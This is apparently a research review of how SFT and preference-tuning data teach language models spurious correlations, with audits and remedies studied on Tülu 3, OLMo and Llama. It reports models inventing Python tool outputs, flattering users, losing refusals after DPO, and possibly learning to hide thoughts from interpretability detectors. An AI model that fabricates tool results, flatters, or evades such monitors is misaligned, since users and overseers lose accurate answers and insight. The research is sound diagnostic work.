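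Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it writes sympy code, it may make up the output. To test whether LaTeX triggers this, the team took problems from MetaMathQA, another math dataset, and added a LaTeX command and dollar signs around the numbers. The use of sympy rose by 50%, and accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong. A benchmark that writes its problems in LaTeX could therefore underestimate Tülu 3's math ability.

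The second test rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction training tasks. Those tasks use phrases such as "You will be shown" and section labels such as "Context:", and they require brief answers such as "YES" or "No". The rewritten questions did not specify a form of answer, but Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and many were a single word. Its accuracy dropped by 14%, presumably because it no longer worked through the problems step by step. On the same questions, the response length and accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B changed only slightly.

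Since the questions keep their meaning, the added formatting must have caused the change in Tülu 3's behaviour. This is much stronger evidence about the trigger than a correlation in the data, where LaTeX prompts may also be harder or come from different branches of math. But each test adds several things at once, so "Context:" alone might shorten the answers, or the effect might require the full layout. The team could also have added markup that is rare in the SFT data, such as HTML tags. If that increased the use of sympy too, the model would be responding to unusual formatting in general.

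The tests are weaker evidence of where the behaviour came from, because they never alter the training data. The comparison with Qwen2 shows that the new format doesn't make the questions harder for every model, and Murray and colleagues attribute the drop to Tülu 3's data. But Qwen2 differs from Tülu 3 in its pretraining as well as its post-training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have been a closer comparison because it shares Tülu 3's base model. If it also gave one-word answers to the reformatted questions, pretraining would be a likely source. Even without that result, the combination of sympy, LaTeX and invented tool outputs is specific enough to make NuminaMath-TIR the most likely source of that behaviour. Short answers to questions with a "Context:" label are more common, and a model could have learned to give them from many sources.

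*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and Sagun, 2025) also found that surface features can work as triggers. It studied syntactic templates, which are common sequences of parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun. It found that models can learn to associate a template with a subject area, and that this association sometimes overrides the meaning of the prompt. In OLMo 2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, trained on synthetic data, the association lowered performance on questions about named entities. A template is harder to notice than LaTeX, and a language model that describes a prompt in ten attributes would probably not mention its template.

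### After preference tuning and reinforcement learning

TURF searches the SFT data, but the bad responses come from the finished model, which has since gone through DPO and reinforcement learning. If these stages erased what the model learned in SFT, the search would be looking in the wrong place. Using the released checkpoints, Murray and colleagues measured how strongly a trigger affected the 8-billion-parameter model after each stage. They followed three learned correlations:

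- short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- code without any introductory sentence after the phrase "Write a Python function"
- a particular type of math solution after a long and elaborate framing of the problem

Later training strengthened some of these effects and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The team found no clear pattern in these changes and no simple way to predict them. They suggest that features that differ between chosen and rejected responses in the DPO data might explain some of the changes.

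The model also kept inventing sympy outputs after reinforcement learning on math problems, which surprised the team. This may be partly because a response with made-up program output still gets full credit if it arrives at the right number. Reinforcement learning also acts only on responses the model produces during training, so if few of the training problems contain the trigger, there are few chances to correct the behaviour.

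### Larger models and longer prompts

The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 share the same SFT data. The team compared them on the short Malay answers, the code without an introduction, and the math solution format triggered by a character's backstory. The smallest model followed the correlations most consistently, but all three models had clearly learned them, and the strength of the effects did not fall steadily with size. With only three correlations, the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit from scale. It may also exaggerate the smallest model's susceptibility to them. That model was the team's main testbed, and its results determined which correlations the team studied, so those correlations will tend to look weaker in the other models.

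Text placed before the prompt had a more consistent effect. Tülu 3 tends to deny true statements about who invented something, and Murray and colleagues measured how often it did so after various example exchanges. Examples of correct answers reduced the false denials, but so did exchanges on unrelated subjects, and so did examples of the model denying an invention, though by less. The team's explanation is that the SFT data contains these invention questions only as short opening messages, so any earlier text makes the prompt less like the training examples.

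The team also ran SURF on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts. These long prompts made failures much less frequent and the remaining ones harder to reproduce. The reduction may have come from instructions on how to handle such cases, or from the extra text alone, as it did for Tülu 3. Testing a system prompt of the same length on an irrelevant subject would help distinguish the two explanations. Tests that use a single bare prompt probably overstate how often people meet these failures in a product with a long system prompt, and they are weak evidence about conversations with many turns.

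## Comparing chosen and rejected responses in preference data

An audit of SFT data has to compare responses to different prompts, so a difference in style may reflect only a difference in subject. Preference data avoids much of this problem because the chosen and rejected responses in each pair answer the same prompt. They share a topic and level of difficulty, so the rejected response serves as a control.

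The comparison also matches preference tuning (DPO), which trains the model on the contrast between the two responses. A pair in which both responses contain a numbered list does little to change how often the model uses lists. But if only the chosen response contains one, the model may learn to favour lists, even if the response was chosen for another reason.

The control is imperfect because the two responses usually differ in many ways. Part of the Dolci preference data uses delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. The stronger model's response is probably more accurate, but it also has that model's usual tone and layout, and DPO reinforces these along with the accuracy.

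### What human voters favoured

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) distinguishes the features on which paired responses differ from the features that predict which response people choose. If both responses in every pair are polite, the dataset can't show whether people prefer politeness.

One method turns each response into a dense embedding, subtracts one embedding from the other, and trains a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 32 latents, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model labels the latents, and any label that fails a check on new pairs is dropped. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, with the difference in word count held constant.

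The team applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while Markdown formatting raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset of human comparisons, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who merges the two datasets therefore trains on conflicting signals about refusals.

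Another result looks like a spurious correlation. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centre or left-leaning. The team read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly unrelated to the user's question. As the team points out, a model can learn a feature that didn't cause people's choices. It could therefore learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

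Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model, which predicts the response people will prefer, on the Arena data to test the effect of the refusal votes. Its accuracy on the safety part of a standard test was 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, without a clear loss on other parts of the test. Swapping removes 1,000 examples that oppose refusal and also adds 1,000 that favour it, so the gain overstates the harm done by the original labels.

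With 32 latents, the method captures broad differences between responses but not rare triggers. It also uses only the responses, because adding the prompt to the embeddings didn't improve its predictions. Finding behavior that depends on the prompt requires a more detailed comparison.

### Searching by prompt and by response

Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire made such a comparison on about 260,000 preference pairs from Dolci. Their reader model is Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on Dolci, the same model they then train with DPO. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the work for a wider audience, presents this as an advantage over asking a language model to read the data, because the latents match concepts that the model being trained already represents. That is plausible, but only a test with a different reader model could show how much it matters.

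The team's SAE has about 65,000 latents, which they group into clusters so that a concept split over several latents counts as one. They then search the data in two ways. The prompt-specific view starts from a kind of prompt:

1. For every latent, subtract its activity in the rejected response from its activity in the chosen one.
2. Cluster the latents that tend to be active on the same prompts. Separately, cluster the latents whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together.
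3. For each prompt cluster, select the pairs whose prompts express it most strongly.
4. Check whether the response differences in these pairs are unusual compared with the remaining pairs.

The result is a hypothesis such as "when the prompt asks for harmless advice, the chosen response refuses more often than in the rest of the data". A count of all refusals couldn't distinguish these refusals from refusals of dangerous requests.

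The global view starts from a response concept and looks for the parts of the data that favour it. It uses 814 clusters of response latents and sorts the pairs into 512 groups with similar content, based on the concepts present in either response, regardless of which response was chosen. For example, two pairs that both involve graphic content can be in the same group even if the chosen response refuses in one and the rejected response refuses in the other. The team can then check whether the refusing response is usually chosen in that group. Sorting by the chosen-minus-rejected difference would have separated these pairs in advance and made the test circular.

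For each pair and each concept cluster, the global view uses the score

u = (latents active in the chosen response − latents active in the rejected response) / (latents in the cluster)

A latent counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of the response's tokens, so a single stray activation in a long response doesn't count. If a cluster has ten latents, and six are active in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, u is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The prompt-specific view instead averages the standardized differences in activation.

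### Why the comparison is not with zero

A positive average u shows that chosen responses express a concept more often than rejected ones. But if chosen responses are longer throughout the dataset, almost every latent has more chances to activate in them, and almost every average will be positive. The team therefore compares each group with the rest of the data:

Δ = (average u inside the group) − (average u outside it)

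The invented figures below are for a group of physics questions.

| Response concept | Average u inside | Average u outside | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed explanation | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Praise for the user | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Detailed explanation looks like the stronger effect when compared with zero, but only praise is specific to physics when compared with the other pairs. A preference found equally in every group has a Δ of zero after the subtraction, but the model will still learn it, so an auditor also needs the overall averages.

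The Welch statistic compares Δ with the uncertainty in the two averages:

z = Δ / √(s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out)

Here s² is the variance of u and n is the number of pairs. Suppose the physics group has 400 pairs, the rest of the data has about 246,000, and u has a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. A Δ of 0.10 then gives a z of about 10. The effect size d is 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.5, which Goodfire's public viewer for the Dolci data labels a medium effect.

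With 814 concept clusters and 512 groups, there are up to 417,000 comparisons. As a safeguard, the team recalculates Δ separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows and keeps a result only if both halves have the same sign. This filter is weak because noise would pass about half the time. The ranking removes more flukes because it uses the smaller of the two half-sample effects, but neither step deals with near-duplicates.

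### Predicted and observed changes

To test the predictions, the team trained the Llama model with DPO on Dolci. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each concept cluster changed. The global view's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes between clusters (R² = 0.9). The prompt-specific view had an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it did worse because many of its prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

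The global view also identified many pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request. In some, the request is framed as fiction, such as a role-play in which a rogue AI has to find a drug dealer. After DPO, the average rate of harmful responses on safety benchmarks rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. Compliance with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones also rose, from 88.8% to 98.8%, which is an improvement. DPO had therefore made the model more willing to comply in general.

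The prompt-specific view showed narrower changes. In the physics cluster, many prompts are confused or speculative questions, and the chosen responses flatter the user. One tells a user frustrated by explanations of photons that the concern is "profoundly valid", while the rejected response only attempts a definition. On 100 new physics prompts, a judge's average score for praising the user rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7. Scores on a broad set of 15 sycophancy tests barely changed, so an ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the effect.

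For 100 prompts asking for resources on sensitive topics, the number of broken links rose from 37 to 412. Reviewers may take a link as a sign of a helpful answer without opening it, though the team did not test this explanation. The model's success rate at naming the benchmark that a description came from also rose, from 8% to 25%.

The strangest cluster is about fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses contain the scene, and the rejected ones are refusals. Probably no one would think to write an evaluation for this in advance, which is a good reason to search the data without a list of suspected behaviours.

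These examples don't show how often a highly ranked hypothesis is correct, because the team chose to report some of the most striking ones. The correlations across all clusters are better evidence of general accuracy.

### Does the correlation show a cause?

The team made its predictions from the data alone, then compared the same model before and after DPO. This is stronger evidence than a similarity between a finished model and one of its datasets. The two checkpoints differ only by DPO on Dolci, so that training must have caused the overall change, apart from randomness in training and sampling.

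An R² of 0.9 still doesn't identify the pairs that caused a given change. DPO raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and the team sampled new responses to prompts from the same dataset, so we would expect some agreement if the training worked at all. Length could also inflate the correlation. If chosen responses are longer and the model learns to write longer responses, many latents will become more active in both the prediction and the outcome. Holding length constant, as Movva and colleagues do, would show how much of the agreement remains, as would comparing the results with predictions from a different preference dataset or testing on prompts from outside Dolci.

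Bhalla and colleagues therefore also changed the suspected pairs and retrained, with very different results for the unsafe responses and the narrower behaviours.

### Four remedies and a planted trait

The team compared four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept during DPO:

- **Filtering** removes the tokens or whole pairs that express the concept.
- **Reward shaping** adds a correction to the loss according to how strongly each response expresses the concept.
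- **Steering** shifts the model's activations in the direction of the concept during training. The response then becomes more likely without a lasting change to the model.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, so that the model can attribute the trait to the instruction. The developer leaves the instruction out afterwards.

The last three share a principle that is easiest to see in the formula for reward shaping. Let M be the normal DPO margin, which grows as training favours the chosen response, and let s⁺ and s⁻ be the concept's scores in the chosen and rejected responses. The loss becomes

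L = −log σ(M + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and λ sets the strength of the correction. The strength of a pair's push on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(M + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)). At the start of training M is zero, so without a correction this is 0.5. If the chosen response contains much more of the unwanted concept and the correction is 2, it falls to 0.12, about a quarter as much. A pair with a correction of −2 gets a value of 0.88. Pairs that favour the concept therefore count for less and pairs that oppose it count for more. The team can also reverse the sign of λ to strengthen a concept such as refusal.

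They first tested the remedies on traits they had planted in Dolci: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding a position on contested questions, and working the word "goblin" into explanations. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to show a trait. For about 5% of the preference prompts, it wrote a chosen response with the trait and a neutral rejected one. The SFT step mattered because DPO has trouble teaching a behaviour that the model almost never produces.

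Training on the planted data produced the intended traits, and about half of the goblin model's responses to benchmark questions mentioned goblins. All four remedies substantially reduced the planted traits. Filtering here removed individual words, so it was less reliable for diffuse traits such as overconfidence, which don't depend on a few specific words. The team didn't test removing whole planted pairs because that would have restored the original dataset.

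This experiment provides more evidence about the remedies than about finding unknown traits, because the team already knew each trait and used separate examples of it to build the detector. Goodfire also reports that the search pipeline identified the goblin trait, but an unusual word repeated across thousands of responses is easy to find.

Formatting was a harder test because the unwanted features occur together. The team tried to stop DPO from increasing bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes, one at a time. Token filtering and reward shaping were the most effective, with little loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. Most methods also reduced formatting that the team had not targeted. A detector for bold text may respond to decorated text in general, so blocking bold text can also remove formatting that the developer wants to keep. Detectors that used SAE latents had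 fewer side effects but reduced the targeted formatting less.

### Restoring refusals

For unsafe requests, the team compared pair filtering, steering and reward shaping on four models. The table gives the average rate of harmful responses at each method's best reported setting.

| Model | After SFT | After normal DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with steering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
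| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 17.9% | 0.3% |

The filter removed pairs in which the rejected response refused much more clearly than the chosen one. Removing them brought every model to about its SFT level or below, which is good evidence that these pairs contributed to the loss of safety. Tülu 3 was trained on its own preference mixture rather than Dolci, so the problem isn't limited to one dataset.

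Reward shaping reduced harmful responses the most, but it caused more refusals of harmless requests than filtering. For Llama, compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.8% after normal DPO to 84.4% with shaping and 96.0% with filtering. For Tülu 3, it fell from 97.6% to 85.6% with shaping and 94.0% with filtering. General accuracy changed little in either case. A developer who mainly wants to undo the damage from DPO may prefer filtering, while shaping suits a developer who wants more refusals than the original data would produce.

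Steering was less dependable. The team first steered the model towards compliance on the chosen responses, expecting training to compensate by strengthening refusal. Instead, the refusal direction lost some influence on the trained model's behaviour. Steering on the rejected responses worked better and lowered Tülu 3's harmful rate to 8.8%. Inoculation prompting, which had suppressed the planted traits, did not consistently improve refusals, and the team left it out of the comparison.

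The weakened refusal direction is relevant to a wider objection to this kind of training. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that optimizing a model against an interpretability tool can eventually make the tool unreliable. For example, a model that loses reward whenever a detector finds a bad thought may learn to have the thought in a form the detector misses. Reward shaping on refusals limits this risk because the team calculated all the concept scores from the SFT model before DPO began. The scores stay fixed, so the model can't reduce its loss by changing how it represents refusal. The team also found in tests that shaping and filtering largely preserved the refusal direction.

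### Narrow behaviours that survived the filter

The remedies were much less effective against the behaviours found through the prompt-specific view. The table compares normal DPO with filtering and with the strongest reward shaping tested on Llama. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Behaviour | After SFT | After normal DPO | With filtering | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the benchmark correctly | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
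| Traits of the fan-fiction cluster (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | none reported |
| Links that don't work | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise in answers about physics (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | none reported | 1.80 |

Removing the fan-fiction cluster left the behaviour unchanged, and a keyword filter lowered the score only to 3.83. The URL filter removed 9,732 pairs, almost 4% of the dataset, yet most of the increase in broken links remained. The audit had correctly predicted these changes in behaviour, but the pairs it identified were not necessary to produce them.

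Bhalla and colleagues argue that the narrow behaviours depend on broader ones. They found a much larger cluster of the same fan fiction in the SFT data. A general shift towards compliance during DPO could therefore bring out stories the model had already learned to write, even without the fan-fiction pairs. A filter may also miss some relevant examples. For both reasons, a developer who deletes a suspicious cluster still has to retrain and test the model.

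Ai2 (2026) describes this research in a September article and is suitably careful about the safety result, saying that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to Dolci examples. Ai2 also says that preference training made Olmo more willing to write the fish stories, although the reported scores come from Llama trained on Dolci. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, says in the article that the open pipeline let them change one component and measure the effect against the official Olmo checkpoints.

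### Tracing a trigger in OLMo 2

An auditor who knows about an unwanted behaviour can rank the preference pairs by how well they match it. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this with a trigger for harmful compliance in the earlier OLMo 2 7B. Its SFT and DPO checkpoints both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also specified "no more than 50 words", the SFT checkpoint still refused, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of samples. A length limit doesn't make the request safer, so the link between format instructions and compliance is spurious.

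To find its source, they took 150 prompts on which the DPO checkpoint complied only when given a format instruction and the SFT checkpoint did not comply. For each prompt, they ran both checkpoints' responses through the SFT model and subtracted the average activations for the SFT response from those for the DPO response. The mean of these differences, which they call a probe, represents the behaviour. They calculated a similar difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched the probe's, with the closest first.

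The top pairs often combined a harmful request with detailed instructions on tone or format, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs had the reverse pattern, so the dataset contained contradictory examples for similar requests. GPT-4o had graded the responses to decide which were chosen. It may have produced these labels by giving more weight to following instructions than to refusing, but the ranking alone can't confirm this.

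Xiao and Aranguri then edited the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They tested the resulting models on 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a format instruction, sampling 100 responses to each. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63% and left the score on grade-school math about the same. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered the math score. Both changes slightly increased unnecessary refusals.

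The team also ranked pairs by gradients and by a language-model judge's toxicity scores, and removed random pairs as a control. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the gradient and judge rankings both did better at the smallest removal size. Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the finished probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every pair that contained a response from any of four of the 20 source models. This is much less targeted than filtering. If all 20 models had supplied equal shares, it would remove about 37% of the pairs, so it needs a control that removes the same amount of data at random. The four ranking methods also produced different sets of models, and the 84% comes from the most effective set. The result is therefore weaker evidence about particular examples than the 63% reduction from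 filtering.

The probe requires a known behaviour, and the team had noticed this one while reading user prompts. They also searched without a known behaviour, by comparing random user prompts with random training pairs and clustering the matches. That search found a general increase in compliance with harmful requests, but they don't claim it would have found the format trigger.

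## Fine-tuning experiments with planted correlations

The correlations traced so far in Tülu 3, Dolci and OLMo 2 are ones that a model visibly learned. The same mixtures must contain many that had no effect, and nobody has a list of those. To find out which correlations a model learns, researchers plant one in a small dataset, fine-tune a model on it, and test the model on new examples where the planted feature and the intended one disagree. (Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in Dolci too, but mainly to compare remedies.)

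### Predictivity and availability

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses two terms from earlier work by Hermann and colleagues. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples in which it matches the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. An auditor can calculate predictivity from the data, but availability is harder to measure, and researchers disagree about how to do it outside toy datasets.

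Availability matters because several features can often predict the same text. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that the loss drops as soon as a model picks up one of them, such as a familiar phrase, even if it has learned nothing about the reasoning. For a yes-or-no choice, the training signal from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the right answer. If a shortcut raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the signal falls to a fiftieth of its starting value, and the example then does little to teach the intended feature.

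The amount of data also affects which rule a model learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the rule with the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of examples, while the intended rule takes 200 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the shortcut has the shorter total description up to about 630 examples. If the shortcut were never wrong, no amount of data would favour the intended rule. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts as the training data grew. More data isn't always safer, because it can also make a complex but unreliable cue worth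 learning.

### SFT, DPO and KTO on contaminated data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied how much of a training set was spurious. They made nine datasets of math problems, questions about a document, and writing tasks with constraints. In some, the correct responses contained an irrelevant feature, such as a date, that the incorrect ones lacked. In others, the correct responses came from an unusually narrow range, such as math answers between 1 and 5.

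Each dataset had a version with 10% spurious examples and one with 90%. The team trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, each with SFT, DPO and KTO. KTO is a preference method that learns from single responses labeled good or bad instead of from compared pairs. This gave 162 trained models, one for each combination. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test questions, averaged over the three model sizes.

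| Planted pattern | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: common words in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Math: answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: a keyword in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: a date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
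| Documents: answers found late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: correct response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing: a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Accuracy rose in nine of these 21 comparisons and fell by more than five points in only four. We can learn little from two further writing tasks because most models scored near zero on them at both levels. Accuracy fell most when SFT models were taught to respond "no answer", and the 70-billion-parameter model had the largest of these drops, from 47.2% to 7.0%.

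Stable accuracy doesn't show that a model ignored the planted pattern. A model could learn to put the word "number" in every math solution and still get the right answer, much as Tülu 3 does with "I hope it is correct". To find out whether the models learned the pattern, the team would also have had to count the planted words in the models' responses.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods do better on math and SFT does better on document questions. But those gaps already exist at 10%, and SFT was trained more heavily than DPO, with three passes over the data instead of one and about seven times the learning rate. SFT also had the largest change, up or down, in six of the seven rows, which is what heavier training would produce. With one run per combination and no training set free of spurious examples, changes of a point or two could easily be noise.

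### Which of two features a model follows

A more direct test uses training data in which two features predict the label equally well. In one series of experiments, researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to sort texts into two classes, one containing only Spanish code and the other only English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language, although sorting by code or prose would have fit the training data just as well.

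The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, and trained on each pair with the correlation running in both directions. For each contest between features A and B, they measured the average log-odds d with which the model followed A over B on the new combinations. They found that a single number per feature, its strength s, predicts the result fairly well:

d(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

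As with chess ratings, the difference between two strengths predicts the winner. If language had a hypothetical strength of 12 and code had 5, the predicted margin would be 7, or odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of language. When the researchers fitted the strengths without one pair and then predicted that pair's winner, they were right 92.4% of the time.

Language and leetspeak (writing "3" for "e", for example) were among the strongest features, probably because they appear in nearly every word. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. If the sycophantic responses in a mixture also share a layout, a model trained on examples labelled for sycophancy may learn the layout instead. A detector built this way would miss sycophancy in any other layout.

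The researchers ran the same contests with probes trained on the model's activations. Probe strengths closely followed how much each feature changed the text's average activation. They predicted the effects of fine-tuning less well, with a rank correlation of only 0.63. Short planted strings, for instance, influenced the fine-tuned models much more than their effect on the average activation would suggest. An auditor therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will pick up a concept that stands out clearly in a reader model, or that it won't pick up a faint one.

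Stating the task in the prompt helped fine-tuning but barely affected the probes. When the prompt told the model to classify texts by how many specific figures they contained, for example, the fine-tuned model usually shifted towards that feature. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that naming the spurious feature can also help. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. Accuracy fell on test reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model in the training prompts to rate ambiance reviews higher, then leaving that instruction out at test time, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about a different concept, such as shoe size, did much worse, so a change of prompt alone doesn't explain the effect.

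Counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. This suggests that a few hundred formal prompts without code might help even in a very large mixture. Adding all the texts of a third combination, labelled by the weaker feature, made the model follow that feature on the fourth combination in 69% of pairs, but consistently failed when the difference in strength was large.

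The researchers are about 80% confident that their overall account is right, but think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. When two features were close in strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model relied on. About 40% of the runs produced a model that gave nearly every input the same label.

### Are spurious correlations surprising?

Another possible predictor is how unlikely the correlation is under the model before fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* introduces GRASP, a method based on the assumption that "spurious means surprising". A pretrained model can already write some code, so a coding example changes it moderately. But it does not already predict that every piece of code comes from someone hiding a vulnerability, so training has to add that association from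 scratch.

The method also assumes that the spurious trait is the same in every example while the task is varied. The trait then pushes the weights in one consistent direction, and the task's effect spreads over many. GRASP uses this in three stages:

1. Fine-tune normally with LoRA, which trains a small added update to each weight matrix instead of the full matrix.
2. Find the strongest direction in each update, given by a pair of vectors u and v (the top singular vectors).
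3. Discard the update and fine-tune again, removing that direction from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Nobody has to label the trait in advance. GRASP blocks only new learning along this direction, so the pretrained model keeps what it had already learned there.

The paper proves that, for a large dataset, the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least about 1 − 2m/(a√r), where a is the strength of the spurious push, m is the strength of the average task push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If a is four times m and r is 25, the overlap is at least about 0.9. If a is a tenth of m and r is still 25, the bound is −3, which guarantees nothing.

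| Training data | Unwanted effect | Normal fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, normal | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 59.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

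The 59.1% includes many incoherent answers, and without them the rate was 4.0%. In the political case, GRASP removed over half of the rightward shift, measured from the original model's 33.6%. The original model scored 1.69 on financial advice, so this training data made the advice worse with either method.

The paper supports the assumption mainly with an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which the same insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the prompts requested it for teaching. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each containing a keyword such as "vermilion". After learning that joy is associated with vermilion, a model also used the word for polluted water and human skin. The less probable the keyword was in its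 text before training, the more it spread to unrelated contexts. Above a probability of about one in a thousand, it spread very little. This pattern held for three model families. However, a misplaced keyword is a simpler effect than a habit that depends on a trigger.

### A habit the model already has

The assumption looks weaker for common but unwanted habits. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed a correct solution. The responses praised the user, confirmed the answer and then worked through the problem. The trained model also tended to confirm wrong solutions, since no training example showed a user making a mistake.

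Suppose a chat model already agrees with users 80% of the time before fine-tuning. Under the 1 − p rule, each example of agreement pushes the model with a strength of 0.2, compared with 0.99 for a trait it shows 1% of the time. Fine-tuning could still raise the rate of agreement to nearly 100%. Most developers would call that habit spurious, but GRASP would not be guaranteed to find it. The paper acknowledges that its theorem doesn't cover associations to which the model already gives high probability, and describes this as correct behaviour because such a factor is not "spuriously dominant". That follows from its definition of spurious, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to remove the habit.

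Nobody appears to have run GRASP on this case. A second reason it would be a hard test is that finding greatest common divisors is a narrow task, so the strongest direction in the update might represent the math itself. Removing that direction could damage the skill the developer wanted.

The inoculation results do support a link between surprise and learning. An instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour makes it less surprising, so training changes the model less. For the restaurant reviews, instructions that produced the behaviour more strongly before training protected better against learning it (correlation 0.90). For sycophancy, the correlation was 0.57, and small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

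### Patterns written as rules

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for correlations that nobody planted, then check whether a model uses them. They show GPT-4o batches of unlabelled training examples and ask it for superficial patterns, each written as a line of Python that returns true or false. Running each line on the whole dataset gives an exact count of matching examples, which doesn't depend on labelling latents or on a judge's decisions.

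They then apply Fisher's exact test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and retest the patterns that remain significant on held-out data. The SAE procedure lacks both safeguards. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI, these steps reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten.

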